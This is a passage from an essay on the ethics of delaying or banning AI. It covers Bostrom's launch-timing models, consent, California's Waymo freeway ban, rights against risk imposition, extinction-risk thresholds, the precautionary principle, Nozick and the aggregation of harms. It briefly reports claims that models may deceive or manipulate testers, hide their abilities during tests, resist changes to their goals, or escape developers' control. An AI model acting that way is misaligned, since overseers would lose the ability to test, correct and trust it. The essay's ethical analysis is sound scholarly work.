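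His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%.

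That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the highest risk worth taking on this measure would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

A more realistic model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people continue to die of other causes. In Bostrom's formula, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

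(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. At that point, waiting slightly longer would cost as many expected years of life through ordinary deaths as it would save through greater safety. If the risk is already below this level, the model recommends launching immediately. The formula gives the following delays. A 10% reduction here means that a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year.

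| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

The most surprising result is the recommendation to launch immediately at a 50% risk when safety work is slow. Waiting a year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, while about 2.5% of people would die in the meantime. When safety work is very fast, the wait is short because the work is soon finished.

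In Bostrom's analysis, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay grows to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries are worth less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay shrinks to 6.7 years. Waiting becomes more attractive again if the analysis accounts for most people valuing their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future of a very long life.

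He also doubts that safety work will proceed at a constant rate. Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study it directly, so he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, it is better to make the length of the pause depend on their results than to fix it in advance.

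A pause in development is useful only if researchers learn something during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. Suppose they carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month. A 12-month pause in which researchers learn nothing adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk and has no benefit. If their work lowers the monthly risk at a rate of 5% a month, the pause adds only about 0.9 points, and what they learn also makes later stages of development safer. The pause reduces overall risk only if it lowers the risk from those later stages by more than it adds.

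Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, push the work into secret or military projects, or let computing hardware accumulate so that progress is more abrupt when it resumes. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### What the model leaves out

Several critics object to the surgery comparison because a surgeon normally asks the patient first. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, complains that the analysis leaves the decision to a social planner and omits much of what people may want, such as for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same complaint in a blog post. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but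 argues that launching superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom thinks concern for other people makes little difference overall, because grandparents who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by younger people who want a cure for their parents. This doesn't answer the objection about consent, which is that even if a gamble is good for people on average, nobody else has the right to take it for them. The same objection applies to a government that imposes a long pause on people who are dying, although those people would usually have had a vote.

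Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk figure stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore values a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that 97% is the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable level of risk. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which his model omits. The model can therefore help add up expected years of life, but it can't be used to decide how much weight the deaths on each side should have.

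The model also treats death as the worst outcome. One critic pointed out that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the successful years would be good, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Other critics said that Bostrom had neglected ways of extending life without superintelligence. He does show that effective anti-ageing medicine would make waiting much less harmful and could justify a delay of 50 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, although the estimate could change his conclusion considerably.

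Even a modest concern for future generations also changes the results substantially. One commenter changed the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this change lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. People regularly make sacrifices of this kind for their children, so this sensitivity seems a more serious problem for the model than any dispute about the discount rate.

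Bostrom told his critics that he does not endorse counting only existing people. He thinks this approach may be one part of a more complicated view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. Barnett is more willing to base policy on counting only existing people, but he acknowledges that his case for faster development depends largely on the risk being low. Much of his disagreement with some opponents is about the facts, since they accept his concern for people alive today but want to slow development because those people could also lose their jobs, political power or lives.

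### Whose benefits count

Counting future people could justify much longer delays. Bostrom showed in 2003 that a very long delay could be best if it made human extinction less likely, because far more people might live in the future than are alive now. Barnett objects that if every possible future person has significant weight, the interests of everyone alive now count for almost nothing. A permanent ban would be hard to defend on either view, since later generations would also lose whatever advanced AI could have given them.

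The most controversial candidates are AI systems themselves. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues against counting the welfare of AI systems in the same way as that of people. If an AI system could be much happier than a person on the same resources, and there could be vastly more AI systems than people, then maximising total happiness might mean replacing humanity. The commentary cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that calls such beings "super-beneficiaries" and discusses a compromise in which they would receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. The commentary argues that people should instead care more about those with whom they have closer connections.

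Someone can give AI welfare some weight without accepting that humans should make way for AI. A decision to stop development does not harm the AI systems that are never built, because they never exist to miss anything. D'Alessandro notes that many philosophers think there are strong reasons not to create people with bad lives, but weak reasons or none to create people with good ones. If the same is true of AI, the happiness of systems that do not yet exist gives little reason to continue development, while the chance of creating systems that suffer is a reason to be careful. If any existing systems were conscious, however, shutting them down could deprive them of something.

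Someone who thinks that creating happy beings matters as much as helping existing ones will reject this answer. They would have to count a pause as an enormous loss. For the same reason, they would have to count human extinction as one too, unless they expected AI systems to flourish after humans had gone.

### The freeway ban on Waymo

A recent decision about driverless cars shows how these rules apply to a product already in use. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company says there was no collision and nobody was hurt. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

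Preventing deaths and injuries is clearly the right type of reason for such a ban, but it is less clear whether the ban would prevent enough of them. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that rate also holds on freeways, and every passenger switches to a car with a human driver, the ban would lead to about 100 injury crashes for every 18 it prevents.

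If every injury counts equally, the newly discovered faults would have to make Waymo's cars between five and six times as dangerous as usual before the ban reduced the total. If the extra crashes under the ban count triple, as harm the state does, the cars would have to be almost 17 times as dangerous. If those crashes count for only a third, because the state is merely withholding a safer form of transport, a danger less than twice the usual level would be enough. Counting every injury equally seems most reasonable here, because the extra crashes hurt passengers, drivers and nearby pedestrians just as badly even though California does not drive the cars that cause them.

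These figures probably overstate the benefits lost to the ban. Some passengers will take a slower driverless ride on city streets, where Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week as of 18 November. The 82% is also an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave around road workers or police roadblocks. The same software drives the whole fleet, so a fault that appears in several cars on one night could appear in many others. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported at the end of November that one of the two recalls still had no fix.

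A short ban while engineers find and fix the fault is therefore easy to defend, particularly since Waymo went further by suspending freeway rides in other states. A ban that continued for a year after a successful repair would be much harder to justify, because it would then be preventing few crashes while the human drivers who had replaced Waymo's cars kept injuring people.

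## Acting on a risk before harm is certain or near

If an AI system would certainly kill 20,000 people, stopping it saves them, but decisions about AI are rarely so clear. Suppose instead that the system has a 2% chance of killing a million people and a 98% chance of killing nobody. The expected number of deaths is still 20,000, and stopping the system still delays a medicine that would have saved 15,000 patients.

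Stopping the system still saves 5,000 lives on average. But in 98 cases out of 100, the government would let 15,000 patients die and save nobody. In the other two, it would save a million people. An official who stopped the system would probably never learn which kind of case it was, because the disaster would not happen either way.

Anyone who goes by expected deaths alone will treat a 2% chance of a million deaths as exactly as bad as 20,000 certain deaths. Someone who thinks deaths are worse when many happen together will consider the 2% chance worse. If the badness of a disaster rose with the square of the number of deaths, for example, it would be 50 times as bad. A theory that starts from each person's own prospects may imply the opposite ranking, because someone facing certain death has a much stronger complaint than someone facing a 2% risk.

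Expected deaths are a sensible guide for an agency that makes hundreds of similar decisions, because good and bad luck tend to even out. They are harder to defend for a single decision that could cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from the average.

### Whether a risk can wrong people who come to no harm

If a company launches a dangerous system and nobody dies, it is not obvious that the company has wronged anyone. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines playing Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, and the gun does not fire. She thinks he has come to no harm, though playing the game was still wrong. Most people would rather be bruised than face a small risk of death, but that preference does not make the risk an injury.

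One explanation is that we all have a right that others not expose us to risks of harm. Thomson calls this the Risk Thesis, and doubts it. In another of her cases, a man clearing his land throws a log onto the highway, and a neighbour who walks to work that way sees it in time. If any risk at all infringes a right, the man may have infringed the rights of somebody in Hong Kong, who could conceivably have flown in and tripped over the log. If the right covers only high risks, we have to say how high. There is also no single risk to measure, because tripping over the log could cause a bruise, a broken arm or death. On her own account, the act in the roulette case was wrong because it imposed a high risk of harm without justification, whether or not we have such a right.

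Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, thinks the victim does have a right. The game shows the usual signs of infringing someone's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify it, a bystander could use force to stop it, and a court could punish the player even though he hurt nobody. If Smith is correct, people whom an AI company exposes to a grave risk have their own complaint against the company, which makes it easier to justify protecting them by law. On Thomson's account, the release could be just as wrong, but the case for stopping it would rest on weighing the risk against the reasons for taking it.

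Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies similar reasoning to AI companies. In his example, a taxi driver approaches a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship, and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse. Häggström compares this to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's choice of whether to release GPT-5. He grants that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but argues that the possible loss was eight billion lives instead of four, that nobody could reliably estimate the risk, and that the taxi driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would put at risk.

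OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on his paper, and no global catastrophe followed. If he is right about the risk, that outcome does not excuse the release, just as surviving Russian roulette does not excuse playing it. However, a long run of harmless releases is some evidence that each carried little risk. His historical precedent is the first nuclear test in 1945. The physicists who studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere judged it very unlikely, but still called for further work in their report. The people who ordered the test did not know that ignition was in fact impossible.

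### Why AI differs from making toast

However, everyone imposes risks on everyone else. Smith points out that making toast carries some risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, yet nobody thinks the neighbour has a right to forbid it. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) takes its name from the objection that a right against risk would rule out all ordinary activities. It examines two replies. One sets a threshold below which a risk infringes nobody's rights. The other allows people to infringe the right, but they owe compensation if they do.

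Smith describes two cases that raise problems for a threshold. In the first, someone picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at a sleeping man. If each gun has six chambers, the risk is one in 600,000, yet a bystander may use force to stop the shooter. In the second, a landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. The pond gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. The river gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance, so the chance that somebody is harmed is almost two in three. If the threshold lies between those two individual risks, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's rights, and the landowner should apparently choose the river. A company that releases a model to millions of people is in much the same position as the landowner.

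The philosopher David McCarthy accepts instead that every risk infringes a right, but says that good enough reasons can outweigh it. This gives a better answer about the river, but it implies that a wish for toast can outweigh a neighbour's rights, which makes those rights look weak. Smith proposes to judge risks by what is normal as well as by probability. Roughly, a toaster that kills a neighbour needs a special explanation, such as faulty wiring, while a bullet that happens to be under the firing pin needs none. On this approach, it matters a lot whether an AI disaster would be a freak accident. Bostrom argued in 2014 that extinction was a plausible default result of AI rapidly improving itself, which would make it more like the bullet.

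AI also differs from toast in who imposes the risks. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to a pool of normal risks, in which each person may drive or cook at slight danger to others and accepts the same danger from them. Frontier AI fits this badly, because a handful of companies impose the risk and most of the people exposed to it impose nothing comparable in return. Those people may benefit more from AI, though, since a patient saved by an AI-designed drug gains far more than anyone gains from a neighbour's toast.

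Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, collects several features that make it worse to impose a risk: the possible harm is great, the person at risk has not consented, someone else gets the benefit, or the person who benefits is also the one who decides. Knutsson thinks the kind of benefit matters too. It may be right to drive less cautiously than usual to get a badly injured passenger to hospital, but not to make somebody's pleasure more intense. By this standard, an AI system that helps to cure diseases can justify more risk than one that makes better videos, though a general-purpose model may do both.

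Häggström wants the public's consent to come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even then, people in other countries would face the risk without having had a vote.

### How much risk of extinction is tolerable

Some risks of extinction are too small to worry about. Häggström notes that crossing a street could set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He would not object to releasing a model with a one in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. A one in a million chance is a harder case, because with eight billion people alive it means 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. Including the 10¹⁶ people who, on one of Bostrom's estimates, could live on Earth in future raises the expected toll to 10 billion.

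Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Someone who always acted on such calculations would have to obey any stranger who threatened a large enough catastrophe, however absurd the threat.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. His own was 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure of his own but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits.

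Accepting a 2% risk of extinction from each new model is very different from accepting 2% overall. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A forum post, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, concludes from such compounding that people should refuse any increase in the risk from now on. Anyone who plans to draw the line later can be persuaded to postpone it again, and if that keeps happening, extinction is almost certain.

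The conclusion is too strong. Repeated risks add up to near certainty only if they do not shrink quickly. If the first release carried a 2% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 4%. A commenter on the post adds that a successful system might make the world safe enough to end the series of gambles. The post makes an exception for AI that lowers the overall risk of extinction, for example by helping to prevent nuclear war. The arithmetic does support a limit on the total risk from all companies, because a dozen firms could each stay under 2% and jointly far exceed it.

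### What experts estimate

Any such limit requires an estimate of the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe in the following five years at 10% or more if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure reported for the five most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The figure for competition between developers was 16.6%. Even assuming practical safety measures, the experts put the chance above 10% for five of the risks and above 5% for all 24.

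These are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy around the world. A million deaths could justify actions that no financial loss could, but the headline figures do not separate deaths from financial losses. Adding the 24 figures together also makes no sense, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

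Estimates of the probability of the worst outcomes vary widely. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation was between 10% and 25%. Both estimates exceed Aaronson's 2% limit, so anyone who accepts that limit and trusts either estimate has a reason to stop.

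Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, as insurers do with car crashes. The survey's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts can disagree by much more. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers, which would bias the estimates upward.

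The estimates are good evidence against the claim that no serious person expects a disaster. They can justify spending money on safety research, and perhaps delaying a release while researchers investigate a specific danger. They are much too rough for a government to use to judge whether the risk is just above or below 2%.

A decision to stop developing AI depends on how much danger stopping would remove, which estimates of AI's overall danger don't measure. If one company withdrew and its rivals carried on, a 10% risk might fall only to 9.9%. A worldwide halt might reduce the risk much more, but few decision-makers can bring one about.

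### Agar's case for carrying on

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argued that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay large benefits. A morning jog slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is still rational for most healthy people because exercise does them so much good. Agar thought that AI research similarly raised the risk of extinction by unfriendly AI from zero to low, but promised help with cancer, climate change and poverty.

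Agar called the risk low because he expected researchers to learn how to control superintelligence. He compared this to building a battery that would take a car 600 kilometres. Even if nobody could do that in January 2016, engineers had good reason to expect it, whereas nobody has good reason to expect a live Tyrannosaurus. He thought progress in AI would itself produce the solution, so any delay would only postpone it. He expected the first AI agents to be clumsy, so programmers would notice bad behaviour and correct it before it became dangerous, just as they could easily fix a cleaning robot that started ramming people.

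Like Bostrom's comparison with surgery, however, the jogging comparison leaves out consent, because the jogger chooses the risk for himself while a company that releases a model chooses it for everybody else. Agar's optimism about correcting faults also looks weaker now than in 2016. Häggström cites 2024 studies suggesting that leading models were close to being able to deceive their testers, and a hidden fault is much harder to fix than a visible one, such as a robot ramming people.

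If the experts are even roughly right, the disaster is not very improbable either. Hardly anyone would go for a jog that had a 3% chance of killing them. Agar's argument still works against people who want to stop AI because of a very remote possibility. He also accepted that researchers should take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, so he did not object to safety testing.

### The precautionary principle

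The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use the lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Someone could accept the same rule for AI and still oppose a ban, because the rule excludes only one excuse for doing nothing and covers only cost-effective measures. Some people hold the stronger view that uncertainty about a disaster is itself a reason to stop.

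A stronger version puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do something that could cause a catastrophe. They must first show that the risk is acceptably small. Häggström applies this standard to AI developers and argues that they cannot meet it with current safety tests. Testers cannot try every situation a model will meet. A clever model may hide its abilities during the tests, and one that is dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers. If he is right, the stronger principle currently amounts to a ban on new frontier models.

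But stopping AI could also cause a catastrophe. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Christian Munthe, who observes that precautionary measures always create some risks of their own. A ban might delay a vaccine until after a pandemic, or let a less careful country take the lead. Supporters of the ban cannot prove that these things will not happen. The stronger principle therefore forbids both building AI and stopping it, so it cannot help us choose between them.

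A defender could give priority to avoiding the worst irreversible outcome. This favors a pause when AI might cause extinction, because a government can lift the pause later. The rule settles many cases, but not the one Aaronson had in mind, in which something else might wipe out humanity if AI did not prevent it. Extinction is then possible with or without a pause, so the defender still has to compare the probabilities.

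*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) makes an unusual precautionary argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with flexible abilities in every domain. Klotz thinks general intelligence is itself dangerous, even in an AI system that shares human values. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without it, while humans have been around for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. Klotz concludes that there is a duty to be cautious, but does not ask researchers to abandon AI. The difficulty with this argument is that humans will remain intelligent whether or not they build AI. If their intelligence is what threatens them, it is unclear whether a second intelligent species would make things worse or help them survive.

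### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

A government that prohibits something because it might be dangerous will sometimes stop people who would never have hurt anyone. Nozick's example is an epileptic who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without an accident, but nobody can know that beforehand, and being forbidden to drive is a serious disadvantage in a society built around cars. Nozick thinks other people may forbid him to drive only if they compensate him for that disadvantage, which might mean paying for taxis.

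Nozick considers three ways society can treat a risky act: prohibit it, permit it if the person taking the risk compensates anyone he harms, or permit it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. Compensating victims is impossible after extinction because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Compensating everyone at risk would be ruinously expensive. If each person would accept one dollar for a one-in-a-million risk of death, a 1% risk would cost $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion worldwide. Prohibition is therefore the only remaining option for risks that large.

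His principle of compensation does not cover everyone who loses out from a prohibition. People who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them do not have to compensate him. Nor do the neighbours of a factory have to compensate its owner for forbidding a process that is efficient but might be very dangerous. The owner loses his most profitable option, but he has others, so he is no worse off than people normally are.

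A company forbidden to train its next model is in the factory owner's position. It can still sell its existing models and do safer research, so on Nozick's principle it would get no compensation, however much profit it lost. Nozick is more sympathetic to people who have no other way to earn a living, so an engineer who could do no other work might have a claim to compensation.

The compensation users should get depends on what the ban covers. If it only stopped companies from training new models, users would keep what they already had and would not be at a disadvantage in Nozick's sense. If it also switched off existing models, a blind woman who used one to read her post would lose something important in her daily life. The people the ban made safer should then pay for a substitute.

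Nozick's principle provides no compensation for patients waiting for a new medicine, because the ban does not forbid them to do anything. They lose only what somebody else would have made. In the example of the delayed medicine, this leaves out 15,000 deaths, by far the largest harm. A government could therefore compensate everyone Nozick thinks it should and still have imposed a disproportionate ban.

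Nozick argues that a government may have the right to forbid something only on condition that it compensates the people who lose by the ban. He is replying to the objection that a government either has the right to forbid something and owes nothing, or lacks the right and should not forbid it. His condition gives a rough test of whether a ban is worthwhile. If people value the extra security less than the compensation would cost, they will not pay, and there should be no ban. The test is less reliable for AI, because the people who gain security live all over the world and each has a reason to let the others pay.

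It is also hard to say which activities are normal enough to qualify. Nozick admits that someone could describe Russian roulette as having fun, or the dangerous factory process as earning a living, both of which are normal. An AI company could say that it is just writing software. Smith adds that making toast would be no more objectionable if hardly anyone owned a toaster. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that the principle's larger project, showing that a minimal state is compatible with natural rights, fails at every step. A legislature could still adopt the principle as a fair way to treat people who lose out from a ban.

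### Imminence and the last chance to act

A harm is imminent when it is about to happen. There are good reasons to wait until then before using force or imposing a ban. The evidence may improve, someone may find a milder solution, and a person planning something terrible may change his mind. But waiting can make the harm impossible to prevent. Suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill her in a week. Tonight he has fallen asleep beside her, and she will never have another chance to overpower him. Her death is not imminent, but few people would tell her to wait until he picks up a knife. A rival to the imminence standard permits her to act now because this is her last chance to do so effectively.

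People who fear superintelligence have a similar reason not to wait. Bostrom argued that humans would have only a limited time to give AI good goals, because a superintelligent system would resist any later attempt to change its goals. If so, the last chance to prevent a disaster could come well before it was imminent. Agar expected humans to have many chances, since the early systems would be too clumsy to do much damage.

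The last-chance standard also needs a probability requirement, or it would permit action against any remote threat that might later be hard to stop. It is difficult to apply because people rarely know which chance is their last. Häggström recommends assuming that the truly dangerous systems are already here. If regulators assumed this before every release, they would have the same reason to stop each one. A better response is to make it easier to act later. If governments built the "Off Switch" proposed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they could wait longer for evidence with less risk of losing the chance to act.

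Nozick thinks that, besides probability and timing, it matters whether the harm depends on someone making a further wrong decision. He uses this to explain why a country may strike a neighbour that is about to attack, but not one that is merely growing stronger and might attack some day. Probability alone cannot explain the difference. Suppose the neighbour has started a week-long countdown on a device that has a 5% chance of conquering the country and will otherwise do nothing. On his view, the country may defend itself against the device, but it may not go to war over a 5% chance that a growing army will invade within ten years. The army will do harm only if the neighbour's leaders make a further wrong decision, while the device needs no further decision.

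He recognises that it may be too late to stop the leaders by the time they make that decision. He still thinks that others may have to hold back, as long as the early steps have legitimate purposes and do not commit anyone to a later wrong. He therefore rejects the last-chance standard for harms that depend on what the other side later decides.

An AI system that could escape its developers' control during training is like the device, because it could do harm without anyone making another wrong decision. If the system would be dangerous only after release, training it is more like building up an army, and Nozick's principle suggests that a government should wait until the company decides to release it. But there may be no safe period before release, because the company's own staff have to use the system to test it.

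Misuse by customers is harder to classify. Under Nozick's principle as he first states it, society could not prohibit someone from publishing the plans of a bank's alarm system, because burglars would still have to decide to rob the bank. He does not settle whether society may prohibit such acts when their only purpose is to help wrongdoers, and a general-purpose AI model has many other purposes. But if a company knew that criminals would use its model to shut down hospitals, the fact that the criminals still had to decide to do so would be a poor defence.

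## Whether small harms to many people can add up to a sufficient reason

An AI product can do slight harm to an enormous number of people, whereas an attack on a hospital does grave harm to a few. Anyone who wants to stop the product because of these slight harms has to show that together they are important enough to justify stopping it, since no single one would be.

Suppose a billion people use an AI system whose faulty display will give each of them an hour-long headache. Hospitals rely on the same system to monitor patients. If the government shuts it down, nobody will get a headache, but 100 patients will die. Nobody can repair the fault in time or switch the system off for only some users.

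Most people think the government should leave the system running, and would still think so if there were ten billion users. But it is hard to find a rule that supports this answer without implying absurd answers in other cases. The possible rules differ over aggregation, which means adding up different people's harms or benefits to decide what to do.

### Adding up the headaches

According to full aggregation, every harm counts, and enough small harms can outweigh any large one. If each patient would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the deaths take away 4,000 years of life. A billion hours of headaches is about 114,000 years. So if a headache takes away more than about 3.5% of the value of an hour, the headaches are worse overall than the deaths, and on this view the government should stop the system. Counting the deaths three times, because the government would be causing them, raises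 the threshold only to about 10.5%, and many headaches are worse than that.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that consequentialists, who judge actions only by their outcomes, should accept that killing an innocent person would be permissible if it prevented enough mild headaches. He compares harms in small steps, from headaches to death. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but it would be better for one person to sprain an ankle than for billions to have headaches. Enough sprained ankles are in turn worse than one broken ankle. The steps continue up to some terrible mutilation, and enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then enough headaches are worse than a death.

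An opponent could reject one of the steps, perhaps by claiming a single death is worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. An opponent could also give up transitivity. In reply, Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. Without transitivity, the death could be better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death, so whatever the driver chose, another option would have been better.

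Even if every harm can be outweighed by enough instances of a slightly lesser one, the steps might also never get down to a headache, because the differences between successive harms could keep shrinking, as in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, argues that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption.

Norcross also argues that most people already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year. The only loss would be some convenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose the limit. Some of the victims are children, and others die from the extra air pollution without ever going near a car, so these deaths can't all be justified by saying that road users choose the risk and benefit from the speed. Carlson doubts that the comparison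 with headaches works.

Full aggregation does not by itself justify killing. Tomlin (2017) points out in *On Limited Aggregation* that a person can believe a rescuer should spare a large enough number of people a headache rather than save one life, and still think it wrong to kill someone to prevent those headaches. A government that switches off hospital equipment is doing something between letting someone die and killing, so even a full aggregationist could hesitate.

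### Refusing to add

The philosopher John Taurek rejected such sums in *Should the numbers count?* (1977), writing that "suffering is not additive in this way." If many people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine. Each of the billion users in the example suffers only one headache, and one headache is not worth a patient's life. He applied the same reasoning to deaths, and denied that a rescuer must save five strangers rather than one just because five is more.

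T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known example of refusing to add up small harms in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An accident in the transmitter room of a television station has crushed Jones's hand, and he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him immediately, however many people are watching. Each viewer can complain only about missing 15 minutes of football, and no viewer can strengthen that complaint by pointing to the others.

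Under a simple rule of this kind, we should help whoever has the most to lose, so in the headache case the government should leave the system running. But the rule also implies that we should save one person from death rather than a billion people from paralysis, which Tomlin finds implausible. Scanlon instead allowed a rescuer to count lesser harms as long as they are serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one.

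### Adding only the harms that are serious enough

Limited aggregation is the view that smaller harms to many people can be added up against a greater harm to one person only if each is serious enough by comparison. The philosopher Frances Kamm defends a version called the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not affect whom the rescuer saves.

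Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a more precise rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two people's claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off that person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
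5. The right option is the one that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, with stronger claims counting for more.

The fourth step excludes the headaches, because a claim to avoid a headache is far too weak to weigh against a claim to stay alive. The government then has only the 100 lives to consider, however many users would get headaches. If the fault would instead leave users permanently bedridden, their claims would be relevant, and enough of them could outweigh the patients' claims.

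The rule needs some reason for ignoring real pain. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, suggests that a person's claim counts only if we could sympathise with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with a woman who would rather keep the use of her legs than save a stranger's life, but not in the same way with a man who would let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also defends limited aggregation by starting from what we can justify to individuals.

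### How a third option can change the choice between two others

The relevance rule has an odd feature when there are more than two options. Suppose a regulator's engineers have time to repair only one fault in an AI system. One fault would mildly impair 100 people, and another would severely impair ten. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, and at these numbers the mild claims together outweigh the severe ones, so the engineers should repair the fault that affects 100 people.

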